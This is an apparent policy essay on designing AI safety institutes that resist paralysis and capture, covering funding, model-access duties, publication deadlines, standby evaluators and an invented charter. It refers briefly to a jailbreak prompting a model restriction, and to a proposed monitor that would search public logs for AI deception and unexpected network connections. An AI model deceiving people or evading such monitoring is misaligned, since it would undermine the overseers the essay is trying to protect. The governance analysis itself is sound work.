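### Seats and votes

For a body with a board, a drafter can define a quorum as a majority of the members in office. The board can then keep working when a government leaves seats empty, as the Federal Trade Commission did with only two of its five seats filled. This rule doesn't protect members from dismissal, and it can leave one or two people in charge. Requiring at least three members would prevent that, but the board would again be unable to act if vacancies took it below three.

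Few AI bodies have a board today, but Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that most of the board would be independent and that the body would test models up to 30 days before release, with testing voluntary at first. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a body, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Vacancies on the new board or at the SEC could then disrupt oversight.

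A holdover clause could read, "A member whose term has ended stays until a successor takes office, for at most two years." This delays the loss of members when a government lets terms end without replacing them, but it doesn't prevent dismissals or resignations. Without the time limit, the side that chose the old members may keep them in office by blocking their successors, as happened with Spain's judicial council.

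A default appointment clause might read: *If the minister has appointed nobody within 90 days, the president of the national academy of sciences appoints someone.* WTO panels still form because the Director-General can choose the panellists. But a minister who can dismiss the new appointee can undo the default the same day, as the US attorney general did in New Jersey. The clause also lets someone voters did not choose make a public appointment. Under the US Constitution, an academy could not appoint a federal officer, so a safer version is: *While the director's post is vacant, the senior career scientist acts as director.* That would have given CAISI a full-time acting head after July 2026, instead of one who also ran NIST.

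International bodies need a different clause: *If members do not reach consensus by their second meeting, two-thirds of those voting decide.* This stops a lone objector from blocking a decision, as votes did at the chemical weapons organisation in 2018 and when the UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel. The objector can still stop paying, leave or tell its companies not to cooperate. Voting is also a risk for states in the majority, since each may lose the next vote.

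### Leaving the tests to career staff

If the head of an institute must approve every test and report, a hostile head can stop them all. A drafter can assign those decisions to someone else: *The chief scientist, a career official, plans the tests and signs the reports. The director may comment on a report but may not change or delay it.* The labour board's regional offices kept closing cases without a board because they already had the authority. The clause has to be in the statute because a new director could cancel a previous director's delegation.

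Giving staff authority doesn't protect them from job cuts or keep the body funded. It also makes a poor chief scientist hard to overrule, so a second scientist should check each report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that kind of double check. It also recommends a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. A government institute would need the same channel for reporting interference by officials.

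The AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill that has gone furthest in Congress, does the reverse. Its text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), puts the director in charge of evaluations and of choosing which to publish, and gives the director the lead in defining which AI systems the centre covers. The bill also lets the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. That should help with recruitment, but it gives the experts no extra job security and no authority of their own.

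### Several sources of money

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, argues that a body with one funder has a single point of failure, however good the funder's intentions. He recommends several streams of money, each with its own legal protection. A drafter could write: *No single source provides more than 40% of the institute's income.*

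How many people control an evaluation body's funding matters more than how many accounts the money comes from. IFP lists several ways to pay for CAISI besides a larger appropriation. The Commerce Department could move money within NIST's research account of about $1.1 billion, or draw on a departmental fund for one-off expenses. Other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre, and a proposed NIST foundation could accept private donations. The Commerce Department controls the first two options, so one hostile secretary could refuse both.

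Suppose an institute has three funding sources, each with a one in ten chance of being cut off in a given year. The chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a thousand if three people decide independently, but still one in ten if one person controls them all. With independent sources, however, the chance of losing at least one is 27% a year, so the institute would have to cope with small cuts fairly often.

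### Money for several years

Time-limited funding can pay for a good evaluation without keeping the evaluator running. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects, all of which relied on research grants, credits from AI providers or coordination efforts that ended with the project. They argue that such support suits one-off tests but not the monitoring of systems already in use. For Africa, they recommend multi-year funding, dedicated computing power and control over what to evaluate.

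A national version might read: *Congress provides five years of funding, which remains available until the institute spends it.* This protects the institute from a late budget or a single hostile vote. But Congress can still cancel the money, as it did with public broadcasting, and a budget office can refuse to release it, as happened to the inspectors' council. The clause also makes it slower to cut an institute that does poor work.

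Wallsten proposes an endowed institute of about fourteen scholars who would study how to govern AI rather than test models. It would cost roughly $12 million a year, which would require an endowment of $300 million if it spent 4% of its capital annually. At the same rate, the $84 million a year that IFP recommends for CAISI would require $2.1 billion. Outside funding also doesn't prevent a host institution from closing a body. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though the funding had not run out, so Wallsten wants his institute to have its own board and no parent institution.

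### Fees from developers

Fees from AI developers could make an evaluation body dependent on them, just as bank fees can make regulators dependent on banks. Kalkar and colleagues compare the current market for AI evaluations to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another.

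One proposal would have developers pay compulsory fees into a pool, which a separately governed administrator would use to select and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in governing the pool. A protected reserve would fund repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. The proposal borrows from the US board that oversees company auditors, which collects fees from the audited companies, and from the fees that drug makers pay for government reviews of their products.

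A law could require each large developer to pay a yearly fee, set by a formula in the law, to a fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. The formula would prevent officials from waiving the fee, but the legislature could still lower it, and companies will lobby for that.

Others would restrict industry money more tightly. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for deciding what counts as "safe". Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, call sustained funding from outside the industry the most useful structural step for independent monitoring. A compulsory pool addresses part of this concern, since a company can't punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But if six companies provide all the money, an evaluator still has a financial reason to want them to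 stay in business.

### A legal duty to provide models

A legal duty would replace the consent that evaluators now need for each new model: *At least 30 days before releasing a covered model, its developer gives working access to the institute and to two other evaluators that the developer did not choose.*

Developers should owe the duty to more than one evaluator because a government can tell its own institute not to ask for access, so CAISI could have a perfect right of access and never use it. However, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and every further evaluator adds another target. The duty also would not override an export control that bars foreigners from a model, or cover a model that the developer uses only internally.

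Where no such law is likely, a contract can partly substitute for one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting multi-year funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, in the same agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one. Ball (2025) proposes instead that private bodies under government supervision certify developers that opt in, and that the law protect those developers from liability when customers misuse their models. A developer that left the scheme would lose this protection, which would discourage withdrawal but not prevent it.

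A simple clause could also require the institute to publish each month which models it requested and when it received them. This would need no power over developers. Rost notes that when a developer refuses UK AISI early access, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Publishing this record would make refusals known, though it would not give the institute access to the model. It might also annoy developers who cooperate voluntarily, so a small institute may be reluctant to do it.

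### A date for publication

The House bill leaves publication to the director. A drafter could instead write: *The institute publishes each report within 60 days of finishing the test. It may leave out only details that would materially help an attacker, and it must say when it has done so.* Under this clause, the officials who paused CAISI's reports in June 2026 would have had to defend each omission separately or break the law.

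An official could still classify the whole report, so the exceptions need limits. Nguyen and colleagues recommend three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the tiers in place from the first day because secrecy tends to spread when its limits are undefined. Kalkar and colleagues would also require a public statement for every evaluation, giving its scope, overall result and limitations. The company could respond, and any unresolved dispute would stay on the record.

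A fixed publication date can expose a flaw before the developer has repaired it. One 30-day extension would usually give the developer enough time. A fixed date also can't stop a hostile director from ordering fewer tests, which is another reason to leave the testing plan to career staff.

Reports to the legislature also need a deadline. The House bill requires an annual report to two congressional committees, but the commerce secretary submits it and it need not contain any test results. In Britain, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained in September that it had asked UK AISI for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The delay may just have been summer scheduling, but a clause requiring the director to appear within 30 days of a request would remove the doubt.

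### Tools, copies and a successor

Rost rates UK AISI's resilience as "strained" and the EU's as "adequate", largely because several EU bodies share the work, while nothing would replace UK AISI. These are one analyst's judgements, and most of the EU bodies have yet to face a real test. Still, there is less to gain from paralysing a body if another could take over its work.

The easiest preparation is for the institute to publish its testing software and keep it in working order. UK AISI already does this with Inspect, which would remain available if the institute closed. Rost calls this a partial safeguard, because software gives nobody the authority to act on a finding. It also doesn't provide access to unreleased models. Test questions need more care, because a developer could train its next model on published ones. At least two bodies should hold the questions that are kept secret.

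Requiring the institute to send each report to named partners on the day the chief scientist signs it would protect against suppression, though more copies make leaks more likely. The House bill would let CAISI share information with friendly institutes abroad, and the broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have it support joint testing with allies, but neither would require it to share a report. A foreign government may also want to suppress an awkward finding, so at least one partner should be a private evaluator or a state agency at home.

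A fallback clause should name the institute's successor before anyone needs it. It might read, "If the institute misses two publication dates in a row, the standby evaluators take over its tests and its share of the fees." Governments that joined the WTO's interim appeal arrangement promised to use it before they knew who would lose a dispute. By contrast, the investigators of chemical attacks in Syria needed a new mandate after the old one lapsed. The trigger for the handover should be a fact that anyone can check, because a hostile official won't certify that the institute has failed. Standby evaluators cost money even when nobody needs them, and they need regular practice to stay competent.

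The House bill would make this harder. It would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave the centre. This would make developers more willing to share, but a state that took over the centre's work could not base a rule on what the centre had learned from them.

### What matters when there is only one head

Quorum rules and holdover provisions give CAISI and UK AISI almost no protection, because neither has a voting board and the government can replace their heads at will. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours a federal agency that could block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If that agency had a single head, it would have the same weakness, and more would be at stake because its decisions would be binding.

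In 2026 the US and UK governments both proposed more money for their institutes. Yet CAISI lost two directors and most of its freedom to publish, and UK AISI temporarily lost early access to new models. A drafter with room for only four clauses should therefore probably use them for access to models, publication, staff control of tests and a fallback.

The design features with the best record at other oversight bodies, such as quorums based on sitting members, address a problem that AI institutes don't have. The events of 2026 made the problems with access and publication clear, but no AI body has yet shown that the remedies work.

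| Feature | What supports it | Value to an adviser with one head |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting-member quorum | Evidence from US commissions | None |
| Holdover | Evidence from US commissions and Spain | Very low |
| Default appointment | Evidence from WTO panels; analogy for AI | Some, if a career scientist steps in |
| Majority voting | Evidence from UN and chemical weapons bodies, including the UN's AI panel | None, except in an international body |
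| Staff control of tests | Evidence from US agencies; analogy for AI | High |
| Several sources of money | Mostly argument | Medium |
| Multi-year money | Mixed evidence from US bodies, and a small study of AI evaluators | Medium |
| Developer fees | Analogy with auditing, drugs and banking | Medium |
| Duty to provide models | AI evidence of the need; little yet on the remedy | High |
| Duty to publish | AI evidence of the need; none yet on the remedy | High |
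| Open tools | Other AI institutes already use them | Medium |
| Shared copies | Argument only | Medium |
| Fallback agreed in advance | Analogy with trade appeals and weapons inspections | High |

### A charter for an invented institute

Suppose Congress creates a Model Testing Institute in the Commerce Department, with this charter:

1. The institute tests every covered model before its release.
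2. The commerce secretary appoints the director. A career chief scientist plans the tests, signs the reports and acts as director while that post is vacant.
3. Six large developers each pay $10 million a year to a private non-profit fund. Every quarter, without waiting for a request, the fund pays $12 million to the institute and $3 million to two standby evaluators. The White House budget office has no say over this money. Congress may vote more.
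4. Each developer gives the institute and both standby evaluators access 30 days before release. State attorneys general may sue a developer that refuses.
5. The institute publishes each report within 60 days and may leave out only details that would help an attacker.
6. Both standby evaluators receive each report on the day the chief scientist signs it. If the institute misses the publication date, they publish the report with the same omissions.
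7. If the institute misses two dates in a row, the standby evaluators take over its tests and its share of the fees.

### Six moves against the charter

If the secretary never appoints a director, the chief scientist acts as one, and tests, payments and reports all continue. The chief scientist then has two jobs, and the institute probably loses influence in Washington, where an acting official has less standing.

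If the president dismisses the director and installs someone who wants the testing to stop, the new director can't hold back a report but still controls hiring and purchases, and may try to move the chief scientist to another post. *Slaughter* left open how far Congress can protect such staff, and the president might argue in court that he may direct their work himself. Testing therefore continues at first but may shrink within months, though the standby evaluators still have their own money and models.

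Even if Congress appropriates nothing for the institute, the institute still receives $48 million a year in fees, more than the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal version of CAISI would need. Congress could go further and forbid the institute to spend money from any source. The institute would then close and miss its deadlines, and its tests and fees would go to the standby evaluators.

If Congress voted an extra $20 million for classified tests and the budget office withheld it, those tests would stop. Private evaluators couldn't easily replace them, because they lack secret intelligence about possible attackers. The ordinary tests would continue, because the fees that fund them never pass through the budget office. If the fund itself failed to pay, the standby evaluators could sue for the money they are legally owed.

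Suppose the commerce secretary orders the institute to withhold a report on a new American model. The staff may obey, even if the order is unlawful. The standby evaluators already have the report and publish it on day 60. If the president classifies it before then, they could be prosecuted for publishing it. They can still release their own test results, which would be harder for the president to classify, although he could argue that evaluators paid under a federal law were working for the government.

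*A developer that withdraws.* One of the six developers refuses to provide its next model and stops paying. A state attorney general sues it, and the institute keeps testing the other five developers' models. If the fund had saved one year's fees ($60 million), it could cover the missing $10 million a year for six years. Until the court rules, nobody outside the company can test the model before its release. The case would be much harder if the federal government had asked the developer to refuse, because the government might support the company in court or claim that national security overrides the duty to provide the model.

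A hostile government would probably combine several of these moves. It could install a new director, cut the staff and classify the reports in the same week, and the institute might then do little of value. Two private evaluators would still have a legal right of access to models, money from a fund outside the government and permission to publish their own findings, which is more than anyone outside the government has today.

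The charter also moves some of the risk to the private fund. If the president appoints its trustees, he may be able to dismiss them too. If the trustees choose their own successors, the developers will try to win them over. As a compromise, several state governments could each choose one trustee, so that no single official controls a majority. Congress could still repeal the charter, but only by a recorded vote.

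### An international body with one objector

Suppose twenty governments create a joint testing centre with a yearly budget of $50 million. A two-thirds majority of the governments voting chooses its director. Its mandate continues until two-thirds vote to end it. No member pays more than a fifth of the budget, and laboratories in three countries can each run the full set of tests.

A government that wanted to stop the centre's work could object to the next director, but the other 19 could outvote it. It couldn't block renewal of the mandate, as Russia did with the monitors of sanctions on North Korea, because the mandate has no end date. If it owed the maximum share of the budget and withheld it, the centre would lose $10 million and keep $40 million. If it closed the laboratory on its territory, the other two laboratories would take over the tests.

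The last option for an objecting country is to tell its own companies not to provide models. This hardly matters if few AI developers are based there. If the country is the United States, the centre loses early access to many of the most advanced models, as UK AISI did in 2026, and no voting rule can make up for that loss. The centre could still test open-weight models and, as an ordinary customer, any model on public sale.

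An evaluation body could also look for publicly visible signs of dangerous behaviour. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitor, independent of any one country, that would search conversation logs posted by users for signs of deception and look for AI systems making unexpected connections across the internet. Much of this would not need developers' cooperation. They concede that such methods can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence on their own.

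Other members could use their markets as leverage. The EU can already demand access to models that companies offer there, and a group of large economies could make testing by the joint centre a condition of sale. An American developer would then have to weigh its government's request against losing customers in those markets, though it would have little choice but to obey if the request became a legal order.

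## Should an oversight body be hard to stop?

The charter for the invented Model Testing Institute would obstruct a president who had good reasons to stop the institute as much as one who wanted to hide bad news about AI. The institute might, for example, have exceeded its remit or kept running tests that no longer found anything.

### The case for being able to stop it

Voters can dismiss a government that fails them, so they can despise it and still accept the system that produced it. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers this one of democracy's great strengths. "But we cannot vote out our unelected governors," he writes in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. If powerful regulators fail and nobody can remove them, people may slowly lose trust in government itself. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter*,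 Chief Justice Roberts says that when the president controls an agency, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

Political control can also improve an agency's work. For decades a White House office has reviewed major rules from ordinary agencies, including the rules' costs and benefits, before they are published. Independent commissions were exempt until President Trump ended the exemption in 2025. In The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026), Susan Dudley, who once ran that office, welcomes the change because the commissions' analysis has tended to be weaker. She concedes that policy may now swing more from one president to the next. The Regulatory Review's *Presidential Supremacy Threatens Economic Stability* (2026) reports that Gensler and Menand are less hopeful and expect more errors and delays if less experienced White House staff replace career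 experts.

National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) has already applied the accountability argument to AI testing, objecting that Congress had neither created nor funded the US AI Safety Institute. Congress has since funded it but still has not established it by statute.

A government may also run out of other ways to object. A WTO member that couldn't get the treaty amended could still block appointments to the Appellate Body. Long before the United States blocked any appointments, it complained that the Appellate Body exceeded its mandate. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), a German foundation, the United States and Chile had proposed almost two decades earlier that member governments should have more control over dispute settlement. Other members rejected the idea, so there was no consensus to adopt it. According to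 Lamp's *Arrested norm development*, governments largely failed to agree on new rules while the tribunals kept ruling, which made it look as if judges were writing most of WTO law.

AI testing methods also become outdated quickly. ABC News notes that companies now deploy many models as agents. If a 2023 law had required testers to use a fixed list of chatbot questions, they would have been testing the wrong product in 2026. Wilf-Townsend (2026) points out in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that agencies often take years to make rules and struggle to pay for scarce technical talent. If nobody can overrule an agency's staff, outdated tests could last even longer.

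### Stopping a body openly

A rule against paralysing an oversight body through inaction would leave elected politicians with most of their control, because they could still repeal the body's statute, change its remit or vote to end its funding. When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, members who favoured closure gave reasons that others could check, one of which is less convincing today. By contrast, the Commerce Department gave no explanation when it removed the web page about the AI centre's testing agreements in May 2026. Love and Garg argue in *Presidential Inaction* that a president who doesn't want to enforce a law must press for its repeal rather than ignore it.

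Some officials argue that winning an election is enough to justify stopping an oversight body. Mick Mulvaney, who ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in President Trump's first term, told bankers that "elections do have consequences". Noll replies in *Administrative Sabotage* that Congress as a whole represents practically the same voters as the president, and that a law needs the support of many more politicians than a president's decision does. He accepts that laws lag behind public opinion, but people can plan around a law more easily than around one person's wishes.

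Paralysis can also limit the next government. In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs observe that a new administration can reverse an ordinary policy change fairly easily, but needs time to rebuild an agency that its predecessor hollowed out. Voters who want the agency restored may therefore have to wait well beyond the election.

Paralysing an oversight body doesn't fix its outdated methods either. The Election Assistance Commission can't update its voting system guidelines without commissioners, so the old ones stay in place when its seats are empty. A law could instead require an AI safety institute to run tests but let its staff change them, with a public review every few years. Legislators could also schedule a vote every five years on whether to close the institute, which would stay open if they didn't vote. An ordinary expiry date would let opponents close it by doing nothing.

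### When repeal is out of reach

A president can win an election clearly and still lack the votes to repeal the statute that created an oversight body. That is frustrating, but the people who created the body had to overcome similar obstacles. If presidents could use neglect to disable a body they lacked the votes to repeal, a compromise in Congress would last only until a president who disliked it took office.

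This reply is much weaker for a treaty that governments can amend only by consensus. The United States could not realistically have repealed the Appellate Body's mandate, and leaving the WTO would have meant giving up the rest of the agreement. *Loophole or Fire Alarm?* takes its title from two ways of seeing the power to block appointments, either as a legitimate alarm for governments that think the institution has gone wrong or as a gap in the rules that they exploit.

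The blockade was easier to defend as an alarm in its early years. Zhou and Gao reject the charge of overreach in the major cases outside trade remedies, though their defence doesn't cover the rulings on zeroing, where the American complaint was strongest. They accept that the charge reflects a real failure by WTO members to do their part as lawmakers. The blockade became much harder to defend once the United States had rejected the 2019 draft that addressed its complaints, because a blockade that no response can end is a veto rather than an alarm.

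Other WTO members besides the United States also see some value in being able to threaten to block appointments. *Breaking the impasse of appointing members of the WTO Appellate Body* defends majority voting on appointments as lawful, but also addresses members' worry that they would lose leverage for reform.

Treaty drafters could give dissatisfied governments a better way to object by letting a large majority overrule, for future cases, a tribunal's interpretation of the rules. WTO members can already adopt binding interpretations by a three-quarters majority, although they have never done so. Such a power helps when many governments share a complaint, but a government that can't persuade the others must still comply, accept retaliation or leave. Some states might reasonably refuse to give up that much control by joining, but the alternative lets one government disable the tribunal for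 all the others.

### When a working body does more harm than an idle one

Keeping an oversight body running also helps whoever captures it. Mulvaney had once sponsored a bill to abolish the consumer bureau. As its acting head, he assigned political appointees to shadow its senior career staff, and the bureau withdrew or delayed major rules on payday loans and other products. It also supported a constitutional challenge to its own structure by a company that asked the Supreme Court to strike down the part of the law that created the bureau. The bureau could have done little of this with nobody in charge.

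A captured evaluator can do harm just by reassuring people. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and an honest institute catches eight of them without failing any safe ones. It passes 92 models, two of which are dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. A hostile new director then drops the hardest tests, and all 100 models pass. A model that passes now has a 10% chance of being dangerous, but anyone who still trusts the institute thinks the chance is 2%. If the institute had closed instead, people would at least know that nobody had checked the models.

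A captured body with the power to punish can do more direct damage. Democracy Journal's *America Needs Independent Regulators* warns that a president could order regulators to favour his friends' companies and punish their competitors. It cites the Federal Communications Commission, which has investigated the president's opponents and threatened their licences. Justice Gorsuch worries that a president can now use several agencies against the same business. The business might survive one commission's investigation, but another commission could then outlaw the way it trades.

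Paralysis does less harm than capture if outsiders would rely on a captured body's decisions they cannot check, and if existing protections stay in force while the body is idle. The labour board came close to this, because several pro-union policies survived while it had no quorum and the restored board later began to reverse them. Paralysis is much worse if people need the body's approval to act, as pipeline companies did when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission lost its quorum. An AI safety institute that only gives advice falls between these cases, because if it stops, developers can still release their models, but without a government test.

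*Administrative Sabotage* also accepts that a statute could be so unjust that undermining it would be right. Its example is the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required the return of people who had escaped slavery. A law that requires officials to measure what AI models can do is far from meeting that exception.

A designer can't build a body that stops only when it has been captured. A president who can install a loyal director can usually also leave the post empty, and will choose whichever is more useful. Making capture visible therefore makes more sense than making the body easy to stop.

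A duty to publish helps because dropping a difficult test is easier than falsifying its result. If the institute must list the tests it ran and explain why it dropped any, readers can see that the 100 passes followed a change in the tests. A rival evaluator that catches eight in ten dangerous models would also publicly contradict eight of the director's ten false passes. Wilf-Townsend similarly argues for independent auditors as an expert counterweight to the government.

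Rivals are useful only if they are also independent. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically under-reported it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the same conflict of interest in AI and proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk.

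Neither remedy works well for secret tests. *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018) describes a similar problem in banking. Supervisors say they can't publish a bank's condition, so legislators can't judge the supervision until a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime. The US government's classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities require the same trust, and a captured tester could go on misleading the few officials who see the results for a long time.

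### Measuring and ordering

Tucker argues that whether an expert body should be insulated from politics depends on what it decides. Expertise alone doesn't justify giving unelected people that kind of power, he says, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. He would insulate decision-makers only where the public broadly agrees on the goal, the legislature has set a clear objective that people can monitor, and the work involves no major choices about values or who gains and loses.

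By that standard, measuring needs much less political control than ordering. Whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus is a factual question, even if the answer is uncertain. Whether to keep the model off the market depends on how much risk people should accept and who should bear the losses. The American road safety agency runs crash tests and publishes the results, and it also sets safety standards. A new government might reasonably weaken a standard that makes cars too expensive, but it has no good reason to change the test results.

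Measurement still involves some political choices, because somebody has to decide what to measure. A government may want its institute to study cyberattacks before bias, or the reverse. Elected leaders should be able to set those priorities, as long as they do so publicly and before they know the results.

| Power | What it settles | Who should have the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which risks to study | What matters most | Elected leaders, in public |
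| Testing a model | What the model can do | Career staff, with rivals who can repeat the test |
| Publishing the result | What outsiders learn | The statute, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details |
| Setting limits, fines or licence conditions | How much risk is acceptable | Elected leaders or officials they can dismiss |
| Applying those rules to one company | Whether it broke them | Officials who must give reasons, subject to the courts |

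Political leaders shouldn't be able to favour or punish individual companies, so the table separates the last two powers. Leaders can set a limit for every company in advance, but their officials should apply it in the same way to a friend's company as to an opponent's.

### When a test result leads to a ban

The distinction is harder to maintain if a test result can take a product off the market. According to Lawfare, the US government first used export controls to limit access to an AI model in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

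It is still unclear how much that finding mattered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports two other explanations: that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and that the order continued the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

Even if the finding did prompt the order, it didn't determine what the government should do. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same things, and that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. Officials restricted the model over a finding that many specialists considered routine. The order also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on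 Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and no test of the model could weigh that harm. Somebody had to judge whether the danger justified it, and voters should be able to hold that person responsible.

The distinction between measuring and regulating mostly disappears if a law makes the ban automatic. Suppose a law bars any model that completes more than 20% of a set of 200 simulated cyberattacks. A model that completes 38 of them scores 19% and can be sold, but it might well exceed 20% if the testers let it try each attack twice. Staff who seem only to measure would then be deciding which products people can buy, so they would need to be under the kind of control that Tucker wants for regulators.

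Something similar can happen without an automatic rule. The Center for American Progress argues that the June order turned voluntary testing into licensing in practice. If developers believe they can't safely release a model without a good result, the evaluator has much of a licensing body's power, whatever its statute provides.

Legislators can keep the two roles apart by requiring a named official to sign each restriction, publish the reasons and let the company challenge them in court. The official could disagree with the institute about what to do, but couldn't alter its findings. In an emergency, the official could restrict a model at once for 30 days while a second evaluator repeated the test. Wilf-Townsend likewise wants independent experts to do the routine testing and the government to keep its national security reviews. He doesn't think complete independence from government is possible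 or even desirable.

Developers will still care about the result even if the roles are separated. Those who fear that a voluntary test could lead to a ban have a reason to show the testers less, so the more a government relies on test results to restrict models, the more it needs a legal right of access.
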